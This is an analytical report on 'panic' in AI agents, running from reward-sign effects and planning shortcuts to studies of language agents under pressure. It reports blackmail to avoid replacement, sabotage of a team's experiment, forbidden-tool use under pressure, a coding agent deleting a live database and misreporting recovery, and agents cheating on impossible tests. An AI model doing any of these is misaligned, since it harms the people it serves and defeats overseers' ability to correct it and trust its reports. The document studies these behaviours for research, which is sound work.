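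Crashing was a good choice under the wolves' reward, though a designer who wanted them to catch sheep could reasonably call it reward hacking. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. Death brings no further rewards, so the agent in effect values it at 0. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids actions that lead to certain death, provided that some other action has positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can.

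Adding a constant to every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. In the 20-step example, adding 0.1 points per step cancels the time penalty. Continuing is then worth 10p, so crashing at −1 is never worthwhile. If continuing and crashing both took 20 steps, the extra points would raise their values equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

The same effect occurs in *imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert, often by earning rewards from a second network that judges how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared always-positive, always-negative and mixed rewards. With positive rewards, the agents failed to learn any of the tasks and kept going until time ran out. In a task with several ways to end an attempt, negative rewards produced shorter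 attempts but fewer successes than mixed rewards. Negative rewards worked best when success was the only way to end an attempt early. An agent may therefore seem in a hurry to finish only because its rewards are negative.

### Stopping the search at a large loss

The clearest experimental model of lost deliberation comes from studies of people. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan routes through six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move won or lost a known amount. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves ahead, which meant choosing among 4 to 256 possible sequences (*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*).

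Nobody can easily weigh up 256 sequences, so a planner has to *prune*, or stop following some of them before they end. Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop at a large loss and ignore whatever came after it.

The researchers varied how much this habit could reduce a volunteer's total. The largest gain was always 140, but the large loss was 140 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for a third. If one route breaks even and another hits the large loss and then gains 140, a planner that stops at the loss never counts the gain, so it always picks the break-even route. This choice makes no difference to the total when the loss is 140, but it gives up 40 when the loss is 100 and 70 when the loss is 70.

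Huys and colleagues found no difference between the groups in the tendency to prune after a large loss, although the groups facing smaller losses should have done it less if volunteers pruned only where it was harmless. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, that tendency was stronger than the general tendency to stop planning early. Volunteers could accept a 70-point loss to reach a gain when the plan was only three moves long, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move plan, they usually avoided the loss and missed the gain.

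People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but this alone does not seem to explain the result. The volunteers gave a large loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain. For a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 to look as bad as the loss alone, the loss would have to count for 240, or 2.4 times its size. Statistical models that allowed for this dislike of losses still fitted the choices better when they included pruning.

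*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* also found pruning after large losses. Huys and colleagues had reported that volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more, but in this later study depressed and healthy people pruned similarly. Pruning seems much better established than any link between it and mood.

An artificial planner could have the same fault. Suppose the office robot predicts the results of several plans but stops examining a plan as soon as the predicted charge drops below the warning level. Finishing the room takes the charge below that level, so the robot never counts the reward for the clean room or the safe arrival at the dock a few minutes later. Alternatively, the alarm might cut the robot's search from ten moves ahead to three. If the shortest route goes over the step at the fifth move, the robot no longer predicts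 the fall.

Thinking less under threat is sometimes right. Suppose one more minute of search would raise the robot's chance of a safe return from 80% to 95%. The robot should keep searching if it has twenty minutes of charge left, but it should go immediately if it has only enough charge to reach the dock, because the extra minute would leave it stranded. Loss of deliberation means cutting the search by more than the shortage of time justifies.

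### Overcorrecting after a violation

Designers often want an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some kind of harm below a limit. A delivery robot might have to make deliveries with no more than a certain number of collisions. If J is the average return, J_C the average total cost of the harm and d the limit, the problem is

maximise J, subject to J_C ≤ d

A common method trains the agent to maximise J − λ·J_C instead. The number λ (lambda) is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of breaking the limit. After each round of training, the program changes the price by the rule

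new λ = max(0, λ + K × (J_C − d))

where K sets how quickly the price reacts. It rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it.

This rule makes λ depend on the sum of all violations so far, not just the current one. Suppose the limit is 50, K is 0.01, and an accident-prone phase has pushed the cost up to 90. Each round, the cost changes by 20 × (1 − λ), using the new λ, so it holds steady when λ is 1.

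| Round | Cost | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 90 | 1.03 |

By round 3 the cost is back at the limit, but the penalty has been rising throughout and is now at its highest. It keeps pushing the cost down to 10, far below the limit, and the agent presumably gives up a lot of reward to get there. Meanwhile the penalty falls too far, which lets the cost climb back to 90. A developer would get a timid agent by stopping training at round 7 and a reckless one by stopping at round 14.

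*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports swings or slow-settling overshoot in most of the tasks tested in Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots seek goals among hazards. It links this pattern to control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to lag a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls.

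Making the penalty weight λ react faster did not fully solve the problem. In one task with a four-legged robot, raising K from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the swings in the amount of harm, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned much less reward. Training mostly teaches the agent to avoid harm when λ is very high and to ignore it when λ is near 0.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy sets the price from three terms:

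λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

with a minimum of 0. The current excess is J_C − d, so the first term disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit and works against the accumulated term once the cost falls below it. In the example, adding 0.02 times the current excess to the price would stop the cost from dropping below 34 and keep it within three points of the limit from round 8. The last term responds to a rise in cost before the agent reaches the limit. In Stooke and colleagues' tests, the current-excess term damped most of the swings while keeping rewards high, and the term for rising cost prevented overshoot.

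*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that the accumulated term can still grow very fast when the limit is tight and the agent starts out unsafe. It therefore replaces the sum with a weighted average. Ten rounds at 40 over the limit add 400 to a plain sum, but an average of those rounds can't exceed 40.

All of this happens from one round of training to the next. A robot whose policy no longer changes would not swing back and forth during a single evening, although it might stay timid if training stopped during a timid phase. But an agent that kept a running tally of its mistakes and became more cautious as the tally grew could overcorrect within one task in the same way.

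### A test that separates panic from good choices

All four patterns can produce the same behaviour, so a test has to compare an agent's choices with the best choices available to it. The tester keeps the task fixed, changes only the threat, and checks whether the agent's choices get worse by its own objective. For each choice, the loss is

regret = value of the best available action − value of the chosen action

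and the size of the panic is

average regret with the threat − average regret without it

Suppose the office robot has twenty minutes of charge, and its display shows this correctly. Finishing the room and then docking is worth 10 points, while leaving at once and docking safely is worth 6, so leaving at once has a regret of 4. If the robot leaves at once on 5 of 100 evenings when the alarm is silent and on 40 of 100 when it sounds, its average regret is 0.2 without the alarm and 1.6 with it. The alarm therefore raises its average regret by 1.4 points per evening. If the robot has only four minutes of charge and heads straight for the dock, its regret is 0, and this does not count as panic under the test.

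By the same calculation, the gambler who plays boldly with a 40% chance of winning each bet passes the test. Another agent has favourable bets and no deadline, and already knows that it must stop playing if it loses everything. It is then warned that failure means deletion. If it switches from one-unit bets to bold play only when it reads the warning, its chance of success falls from 58% to 36% and it fails the test.

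The threat must not change the payoffs. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, only the size of the large loss differed between groups. This made the comparison unusually clean, but it also meant that the groups gave up different amounts of income even though they pruned to the same extent. A tester who looked only at income would have concluded that some groups were choosing worse than others.

Real alarms also carry information, so an agent trained to associate them with an almost empty battery is right to react to one unless it has good reason to trust the display more. The tester should check the agent's value estimates in both conditions. If the alarm leads the robot to estimate that it has only four minutes left, leaving is a sensible choice based on a false estimate. If it leaves even though its estimates still rank finishing the room highest, the fault is in how it selects actions. Testing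 the robot with a harmless light as noticeable as the alarm would help to rule out distraction.

Tests should also include tasks in which haste is wrong. Some imitation-learning programs wrongly give the end of an attempt a value of 0, which can bias an agent towards finishing early whatever the task. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two tiny tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the attempt. Each step earns −1 in the first task and +1 in the second. A good agent ends the attempt early only in the first task. A program biased towards ending early does so in both, so it scores very well in the first and badly in the second.

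The hardest part is fixing the objective before the threat appears. In the example of the overshooting price, an agent at round 3 may be choosing very well if 1.9 is the true price of a collision. But the designers want it to earn as much as possible within the limit, and by that objective it is becoming much too cautious. Jiang and colleagues' model of agentic pressure raises the same difficulty, because in it pressure can change the weights in the agent's decision. If the tester accepts whatever weights the agent has at the moment of choice, almost any behaviour can count as optimal. Language agents have no written objective to consult, so the tester would have to take one from the instructions or the score that the agent was told to pursue.

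### Whether "panic" is the wrong word

The word "panic" describes a human emotion, so using it for a robot suggests fear, a racing heart and perhaps suffering. None of the mechanisms here provides evidence of those things, since a search limit and a rising penalty are ordinary software.

The test uses only the agent's options, its objective and its choices with and without the threat. Researchers have defined other loaded words just as plainly. Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions. Huys and colleagues call pruning "Pavlovian" because a loss triggers it in a fixed way, whatever the eventual result, so the definition does not depend on how the volunteers felt.

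The word "panic" can still mislead engineers by suggesting that every case has the same cause. A robot that stops searching too soon needs a search limit that accounts for the time it actually has, while a training run that overcorrects needs a penalty that settles once the violation ends.

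## How language agents behave under threat and pressure

In 2025 Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player leads a party of creatures through caves and battles. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built the software that connected the model to the game. When the party was low on health, or on the points that limit how often creatures can use their moves, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the party or escape immediately. Google's developers called this pattern "Agent Panic".

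Healing a weak party is usually sensible, so this alone isn't panic. More worryingly, the model completely stopped using its pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini instructed to work out routes across the map, for stretches of play. A party needs a good route even more when it has to leave a cave quickly. If low health caused the lapse, the model was making worse choices under threat, and "loss of deliberation" would be the best description.

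The evidence for the link is informal. Google's developers called the drop in reasoning "qualitatively observable" and said Twitch viewers had noticed it too. They did not report how often the model used the pathfinder at low health compared with full health. Viewers may also have remembered the lapses that came with talk of danger and overlooked the others.

Low health also tends to come late in a long cave, after many turns. The software replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000 turns, so mistakes could enter the summaries and stay there. The model could also fixate when nothing threatened its party. At several points it spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in a later remake of the game.

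Setbacks did not always make the model play worse. After losing to one opponent, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures and won the rematch. When a software quirk trapped it on a road, it tried various escapes for four hours before flying out, which players rarely need to do.

In a fair test, the tester would save the game halfway through a cave and restart it many times from that point, with the party's health either full or nearly empty. The model's memory would then be the same in both conditions. Because low health changes what the model should do, the tester would give the model the same destination each time and compare only how well it gets there.

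### Switching creatures too often

An earlier Pokémon agent had led researchers to write about panic. In *POKÉLLMON* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024), GPT-4 fought one-on-one battles in which a player either attacks or switches to another creature each turn. Switching uses up the turn, so the new creature takes whatever attack the opponent has chosen.

Against a powerful opponent, the agent sometimes switched team members on consecutive turns, which Hu and colleagues call "panic switching". In one battle it switched three times in a row, and the opponent used those turns to quadruple its attack strength, then quickly defeated the agent's whole team.

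The researchers compared four ways of choosing an action, with 100 battles each against a scripted opponent.

| How GPT-4 chose its action | Switch rate | Switches made straight after another switch | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 17.05% | 6.21% | 58% |
| After writing out its reasoning | 26.15% | 10.77% | 54% |
| By taking the most common of three answers | 16.00% | 1.99% | 64% |
| By picking the best of three options | 19.70% | 5.88% | 60% |

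The agent clearly switched more often when it wrote out its reasoning, but whether this lowered its win rate is less clear. The paper's text reports a six-point drop while its results show a four-point drop, and with 100 battles per method, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

Most of the rise in consecutive switches may also come from more switching in general, since the overall switch rate rose by about half. If consecutive switches had risen in proportion, they would have made up about 9.5% of switches, compared with the 10.77% Hu and colleagues observed.

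Hu and colleagues also varied the agent's reasoning rather than the threat, so the comparison can't show that powerful opponents cause the behaviour. Their evidence for that is the agent's written reasoning, which focused on the opponent's strength and the weakness of the agent's own creature. But the agent kept no long-term plan from one turn to the next, which they list as a weakness. Withdrawing a creature at a disadvantage can look right on any single turn, especially after the agent has written out the disadvantage. An agent that decides afresh each turn could therefore keep switching without anything like panic.

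### The agent that wrote that it had panicked

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and panicked.

This statement is weak evidence about the cause. The agent wrote it after the event, in reply to a user who wanted an explanation, and people often explain a terrible mistake by saying "I panicked". A language model can produce that sentence whether or not anything in its processing changed when the empty results appeared. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, so its account of the incident was unreliable in at least one other respect.

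The agent may have overwritten the database simply because the empty results led it to believe there was no data to lose. In that case, it would have held a false belief rather than become worse at making decisions. To tell these explanations apart, an engineer would have to rerun the session from just before the deletion, both with the empty results and with a harmless message in their place, and check what the agent believed about the data each time.

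### Measuring rule-breaking as pressure rises

Controlled studies can vary the pressure on an agent. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in settings where an AI system could copy itself or gain resources. In each job, the agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions stated that both tools would complete the task, identified the forbidden one and described the harm it would do.

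Every correct call to the safe tool returned an error and a statement that the fault lay in the underlying system, not in the agent's request. After up to 12 turns, or earlier if the agent gave up, it received a message that increased the pressure. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or got through all 12 of these messages.

Each run used one of six kinds of pressure. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Messages about the agent's survival began with rumours that the organisation might replace it and ended with replacement almost certain. The senders also became more senior, from automated notifications to executives and board members.

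The score is the percentage of jobs in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any point. Across the 12 models, it averaged 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. The last column below is calculated from the first.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages | If every round carried the same risk as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
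| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Over 99% |

The calculation matters because the two scores give the agent different numbers of chances. The first covers a single round, while the second covers 13 rounds and up to 156 turns. If an agent has the same probability p of using the forbidden tool in every round, its chance of using it at least once is

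1 − (1 − p)¹³

For GPT-4o, p is 0.047 and the calculation gives 47%, almost exactly the score Sehwag and colleagues measured. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did clearly worse than predicted.

The messages may still have affected the others. The calculation treats each round as independent, but an agent that refuses once in a job will probably refuse again. Repetition alone would therefore produce a smaller rise than the last column suggests, though nobody can tell from these scores how much smaller. The missing control is a set of runs with the same number of follow-up messages, worded neutrally, such as "Please continue with the task."

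Sehwag and colleagues also found that many models used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message. More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came at that point. The experiment's design produces some of this pattern, which makes it weaker evidence of a sudden loss of control than it appears. GPT-4o often gave up on the task, and each time the software sent the next pressure message. The model's next action therefore had to come immediately after that message, whatever the message contained.

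#### Whether the agents were choosing badly

When Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the results. If the agent's objective includes obeying that rule, its best option each time it made a forbidden call was to stop and report the failure.

Some of the messages make this less certain because they change the stakes. Under time pressure, the predicted damage from delay rises from less than 5% of operations to more than 95%. An agent that weighs harms might reasonably decide that breaking the rule would now do less harm than delaying, so the panic test, which keeps the payoffs fixed, doesn't fully apply. The threat to replace the agent fits the test better, since it mostly concerns what will happen to the agent.

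But all six kinds of pressure increased rule-breaking, and two of them weren't threats. In one, the agent was offered more influence and recognition if it finished the task. In the other, it was told that fewer people were checking its actions. An agent that breaks rules in either case is responding to an incentive.

The name of the forbidden tool also had a large effect. In one job, the researchers replaced a name about forcing a way to higher access rights with one about turning on direct access to logs, but kept the tool's function and the warnings the same. Across all jobs, such changes raised o4-mini's final score from 15.8% to 59.3%, while the full series of pressure messages had raised it only from 7.8% to 15.8%. The milder names also added more than the pressure did for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models seem to have relied heavily on alarming words to recognise a bad action, which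 is a weakness even when nothing threatens them.

Another model sorted the reasons the tested models gave for using the forbidden tool. The most common was that the task required it. Many also mentioned the pressure, especially GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B. Such explanations can be inaccurate, as the Replit agent's were, but they also suggest that an agent that breaks a rule to finish its job may be pursuing its goal methodically.

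### Threats of replacement

In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the best-known scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company. It learns that the company will soon replace it and that an executive is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

Blackmail of this kind may be deliberate rather than hasty. The model has to identify the affair as leverage, work out who can stop the replacement and write a convincing threat. If its goal is to continue its work, which requires it to keep running, blackmail might even be the best plan available. The fault would then be that the model uses blackmail to pursue its goal, and the threat of replacement would have revealed that fault rather than caused it. The blackmail would count as panic only if it were a worse choice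 than the alternatives, judged by an objective that the model followed when it was not under threat.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. They used simulated workplaces to look for new failures in 14 newer models from several companies.

Some models misbehaved seriously even when they weren't threatened. In one scenario, an agent objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues found similar sabotage by Gemini in a scenario where the agent did face shutdown. Since the two scenarios differ in many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the threat. The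 researchers also searched for situations that would produce failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that the situation is a test. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the experiment scenario might be an evaluation, which was more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The rates are too similar, and the runs too few, to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does.

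Suspicion that a scenario is staged could make a model behave better or worse. A model that expects to be graded has a reason to behave well, but one that treats the scenario as fiction may act out the story that the set-up suggests. The blackmail scenario invites the second response, because emails revealing both an affair and an imminent replacement look like the opening of a plot. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A scenario built for that purpose can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how models behave under ordinary threats.

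### Making a model calmer from the inside

Changing the threat in a scenario usually also changes the text, the stakes and perhaps how suspiciously the model treats the scenario. To avoid this, a 2026 experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the same blackmail scenario every time and changed the model's internal activity instead.

Gemma blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. The experimenter first looked for an internal signal to predict which runs would end in blackmail. None was detectable when the model noticed its leverage, but by the end of the model's reasoning, a simple statistical classifier could separate blackmail runs from the others with an AUROC of about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

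Pushing the model's activity away from this "about to blackmail" signal barely changed the blackmail rate, which stayed between 53% and 60%. Removing the signal from every layer of the network reduced the rate to zero, but only because the model then wrote nonsense.

The experimenter next took 20 pairs of sentences, each describing the same situation once in a desperate tone and once in a calm one. The difference between the model's internal responses to the two versions gave a direction from calm to desperate. *Steering* means adding some amount of such a direction to the model's activity while it works.

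| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with coherent text |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm, double strength | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperate | 80% | 80% |
| Towards desperate, double strength | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, double strength | 0% | 0% |

The strongest result is the drop in blackmail from 67% to 13% under calm steering, while all the text stayed coherent. The percentages fit 15 runs per condition, so this would be a fall from 10 runs to 2, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise to 80% under desperate steering would be only two extra runs and could easily be chance.

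Steering the model in random directions at double strength destroyed its text, while calm steering at the same strength left most of it intact. This suggests that the calm direction did more than disrupt the model. However, the experimenter didn't test random directions at the lower strength, where the clearest result appeared, so weak steering in an unrelated direction might also have reduced blackmail.

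Calmness also may not have been the cause. The desperate direction and the "about to blackmail" direction overlapped considerably (cosine similarity of about 0.75), yet only one worked for steering. The experimenter applied them at different layers and strengths, which may explain the difference. The experimenter was about 80% confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50% confident that the interpretation is right.

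The experiment meets one requirement of the panic test better than PropensityBench does, because the options and the stakes stayed the same. However, it measured how often the model did something harmful, not how well it chose. Calm steering might make a model less likely to take any bold action, including useful ones. Applying the same steering to tasks where acting quickly is right could test this. If calm steering made the model miss real emergencies, the lower blackmail rate would not be a sign of better judgement.

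### Urgent wording, long transcripts and human examples

A pressure message is also an instruction. When a board member demands a result within the hour, a model trained to follow instructions may take this as permission to ignore an earlier rule, which would look the same as panic. In a 2025 post cited in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda similarly asked whether models that resist shutdown are trying to preserve themselves or have received ambiguous instructions. Testers can reduce the ambiguity by ending every message with a reminder that the rule still applies. If rule-breaking then almost disappears while the threat remains, obedience explains the earlier rule-breaking better than panic does.

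Agents also break rules when nobody sends them urgent messages. Jiang and Tang tested this with a travel-planning task that had a budget and other limits. In one version, they extended the task from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50. In another, they made the tools return occasional errors and incomplete results. The agents kept to the limits less often in both versions, which Jiang and Tang attribute to pressure from the situation itself.

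Forgetting explains the longer version at least as well. The agents broke the user's specific requirements, such as the budget or the type of food, more often than common-sense ones. A model can infer from general knowledge that a traveller can't be in two cities at once, but it can learn the budget only from the transcript. If it loses track of earlier text, it would miss requirements like the budget. Tool errors also make transcripts longer, so that version doesn't rule out forgetting either.

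Long transcripts are a weaker explanation for the PropensityBench results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool, it did so at about the first of the 12 pressure levels on average, and the average across all models was between the second and third. Most of these failures happened well before the transcript reached full length.

Jiang and Tang then gave agents directly conflicting demands, such as a ban on flying and a deadline they could meet only by flying. In some of these cases the agents should have refused, but they often broke the rule, much as other agents cheat on impossible tests. Models with more advanced reasoning got worse faster because they wrote justifications for breaking the rule. This resembles the extra switching that Hu and colleagues saw when GPT-4 wrote out its thoughts. In both cases the model's next action depends on what it has just written, so writing about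 how desperate the situation is can influence what it does.

Those paragraphs probably draw heavily on human writing. Language models learn from stories, forum posts and game commentaries in which people in danger write urgently and often act rashly. A model may copy the urgent tone without making worse decisions, in which case "panic" describes only its style. But if it also copies the rash actions, it meets the definition of panic-driven optimisation, even if imitation is the cause. A tester could measure the influence of style by describing the same danger once in dramatic language and once as a plain probability of failure.

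A better experiment than any of these would change PropensityBench so that the safe tool worked on 30% of attempts instead of never. With ten attempts left, an agent that kept trying the safe tool would succeed about 97% of the time without breaking any rule, so turning to the forbidden tool would clearly be a mistake. Half the agents would receive threats between attempts, and the other half would receive neutral messages of the same length from the same sender. If both groups used the forbidden tool equally often, repeated failure would be enough to explain its use. If the threatened group used it more, while still correctly estimating its chances with the safe tool, that would be much stronger evidence of panic than an agent's own account.

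## How the three failures cause and mask one another

An inflated estimate can lead an agent to a hack, repeated failure at a task can push it to cheat, and a successful cheat can make a wrong estimate look right. Researchers have measured the first two effects in at least some settings, but the claim that cheating hides overconfidence rests mostly on argument.

### From overestimated rewards to hacking

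Because of maximisation bias, an agent tends to choose options whose value it overestimates. That alone isn't reward hacking, since the agent never receives the extra reward it predicted. But a reward model's score is both an estimate of the true reward and the reward the agent receives, so the agent does get extra reward for an answer the model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt, one of which is rare. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, and the rare answer has a lot of that feature.

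| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In ordinary use the proxy looks good because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But with best-of-n selection, the agent submits C whenever C appears among its n answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Answers written | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
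|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

From 19 answers onwards, the agent would do better to submit its first answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar pattern for five outputs, in which true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. But the overrated output need not be rare. When another proxy's largest error was on the most common output, even a limited form of optimisation reduced true reward to about 0.04.

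Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on GSM8K, the set of maths problems. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. A large prediction error means that an answer is unfamiliar, so they used

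adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy now peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 answers. The language model and the problems were the same, so this is good evidence that unsupported scores caused most of the decline.

The reward model did much worse on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Picking the most familiar answer regardless of its score gave 22.9% at best and 22.1% at 512 answers. But a penalty on unfamiliar answers can't help when the reward model misjudges a common one. Adding more reward models has a similar limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even models with different pretraining share some errors, which an agent can still exploit.

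All of this concerns overconfidence in the scorer. An agent that is overconfident about its own ability might cheat less at first, since it expects to succeed honestly. But it may take on work it can't do, as the models in Barkan and colleagues' study did with programming contracts, and then fail. Whether that leads to more cheating depends on how failure affects the agent.

### From failing tasks to cheating

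In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct result was 2, but the altered test expected 3. They told the agents to put the instructions first, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The "one-off" version changed a single expected result. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that contradicted it.

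The instructions told agents to stop and report any flawed test. On 349 repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of the conflicting tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks. On the same conflicting tasks, o3 cheated in 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of the one-off tasks taken from programming contests.

These rates show how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly, but not that the prospect of failure makes them do it. On a solvable task a pass may be honest, so the benchmark has no matching rate for comparison. The experiments that varied other conditions give mixed support:

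- **Repeated failure.** Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks from 33% to 38%. Several submissions also mean several chances to cheat. On the other hand, the agents could run the tests themselves before submitting, so even those with one submission may have seen failures.
- **Difficulty.** Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This counts against a simple story in which harder tasks create more pressure, but only weakly, because the altered tests made every task impossible. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a hard task may also require more work.
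- **Wording.** On the contest tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced a request to follow the specification and pass all tests with an instruction to stop at a flawed test. The prospect of failure was the same in both cases.

In a 2025 chess study by Palisade Research, models facing a stronger engine interfered with the game. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard that as a toy setting and test models in eight others. In one, an agent was short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording invalid sales. This setting had one of the highest exploitation rates, but so did a multiple-choice quiz in which the prompt revealed that a wrong answer would score highly and nothing threatened the model with failure. Further reinforcement learning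 on reasoning raised the overall exploitation rate by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of models, so what a model learnt in training also matters a great deal.

#### Changing the sense of failure inside a model

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that failure itself can drive cheating. The researchers had three open models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The difference between a model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story gave a direction they call "task badness".

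As a check on what the direction measured, each model was told that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at about 10 failures, but did not rise comparably with M.

When Qwen3.6-27B worked on an ImpossibleBench task, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's internal activity over the ten turns before a cheat. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. The rise distinguished cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. But 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level led to cheating.

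The researchers then subtracted part of the "task badness" direction while the model worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount cut this to 39%. Subtracting the same amount of a "desperation" direction cut it to 64%, "task impossibility" to 80% and "nostalgia" to 83%, while a random direction had no effect. On a second task, adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

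At these moderate doses the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. The experiment comes close to the test for panic because the model's choices changed while the task, the rules and its belief about its chances stayed the same. If the objective includes leaving the tests alone, as the instructions required, adding task badness made those choices worse.

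The steering strengths that changed cheating were about ten times as large as the rise in task badness that occurs without steering, so task badness probably explains only part of the cheating in unsteered runs. The link between task badness and cheating also varied between models. In Gemma-4-31B, steering could raise or lower cheating on ImpossibleBench, but it had no effect on a business task whose rules didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's file was allowed. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the task badness direction reduced cheating, but adding more of it did not increase cheating, and runs that failed honestly had as much task badness as runs that cheated.

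### What a successful hack hides

When an agent overrates its work, a failed test normally corrects the agent's judgement, or at least the developer's. Gaming the test prevents this correction. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that correct work passes divided by the probability that incorrect work passes.

Suppose correct work always passes the tests and 5% of wrong work does too. Correct work is then 20 times as likely to pass as wrong work, so a pass should raise a developer's confidence that the work is correct from 60% to 97%. If the agent games the tests on half of the wrong work they would otherwise catch, 52.5% of wrong work passes. Correct work is then only 1.9 times as likely to pass, and a pass should raise confidence to only 74%. A developer who doesn't know about the gaming would still be 97% confident, which is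 23 points too high.

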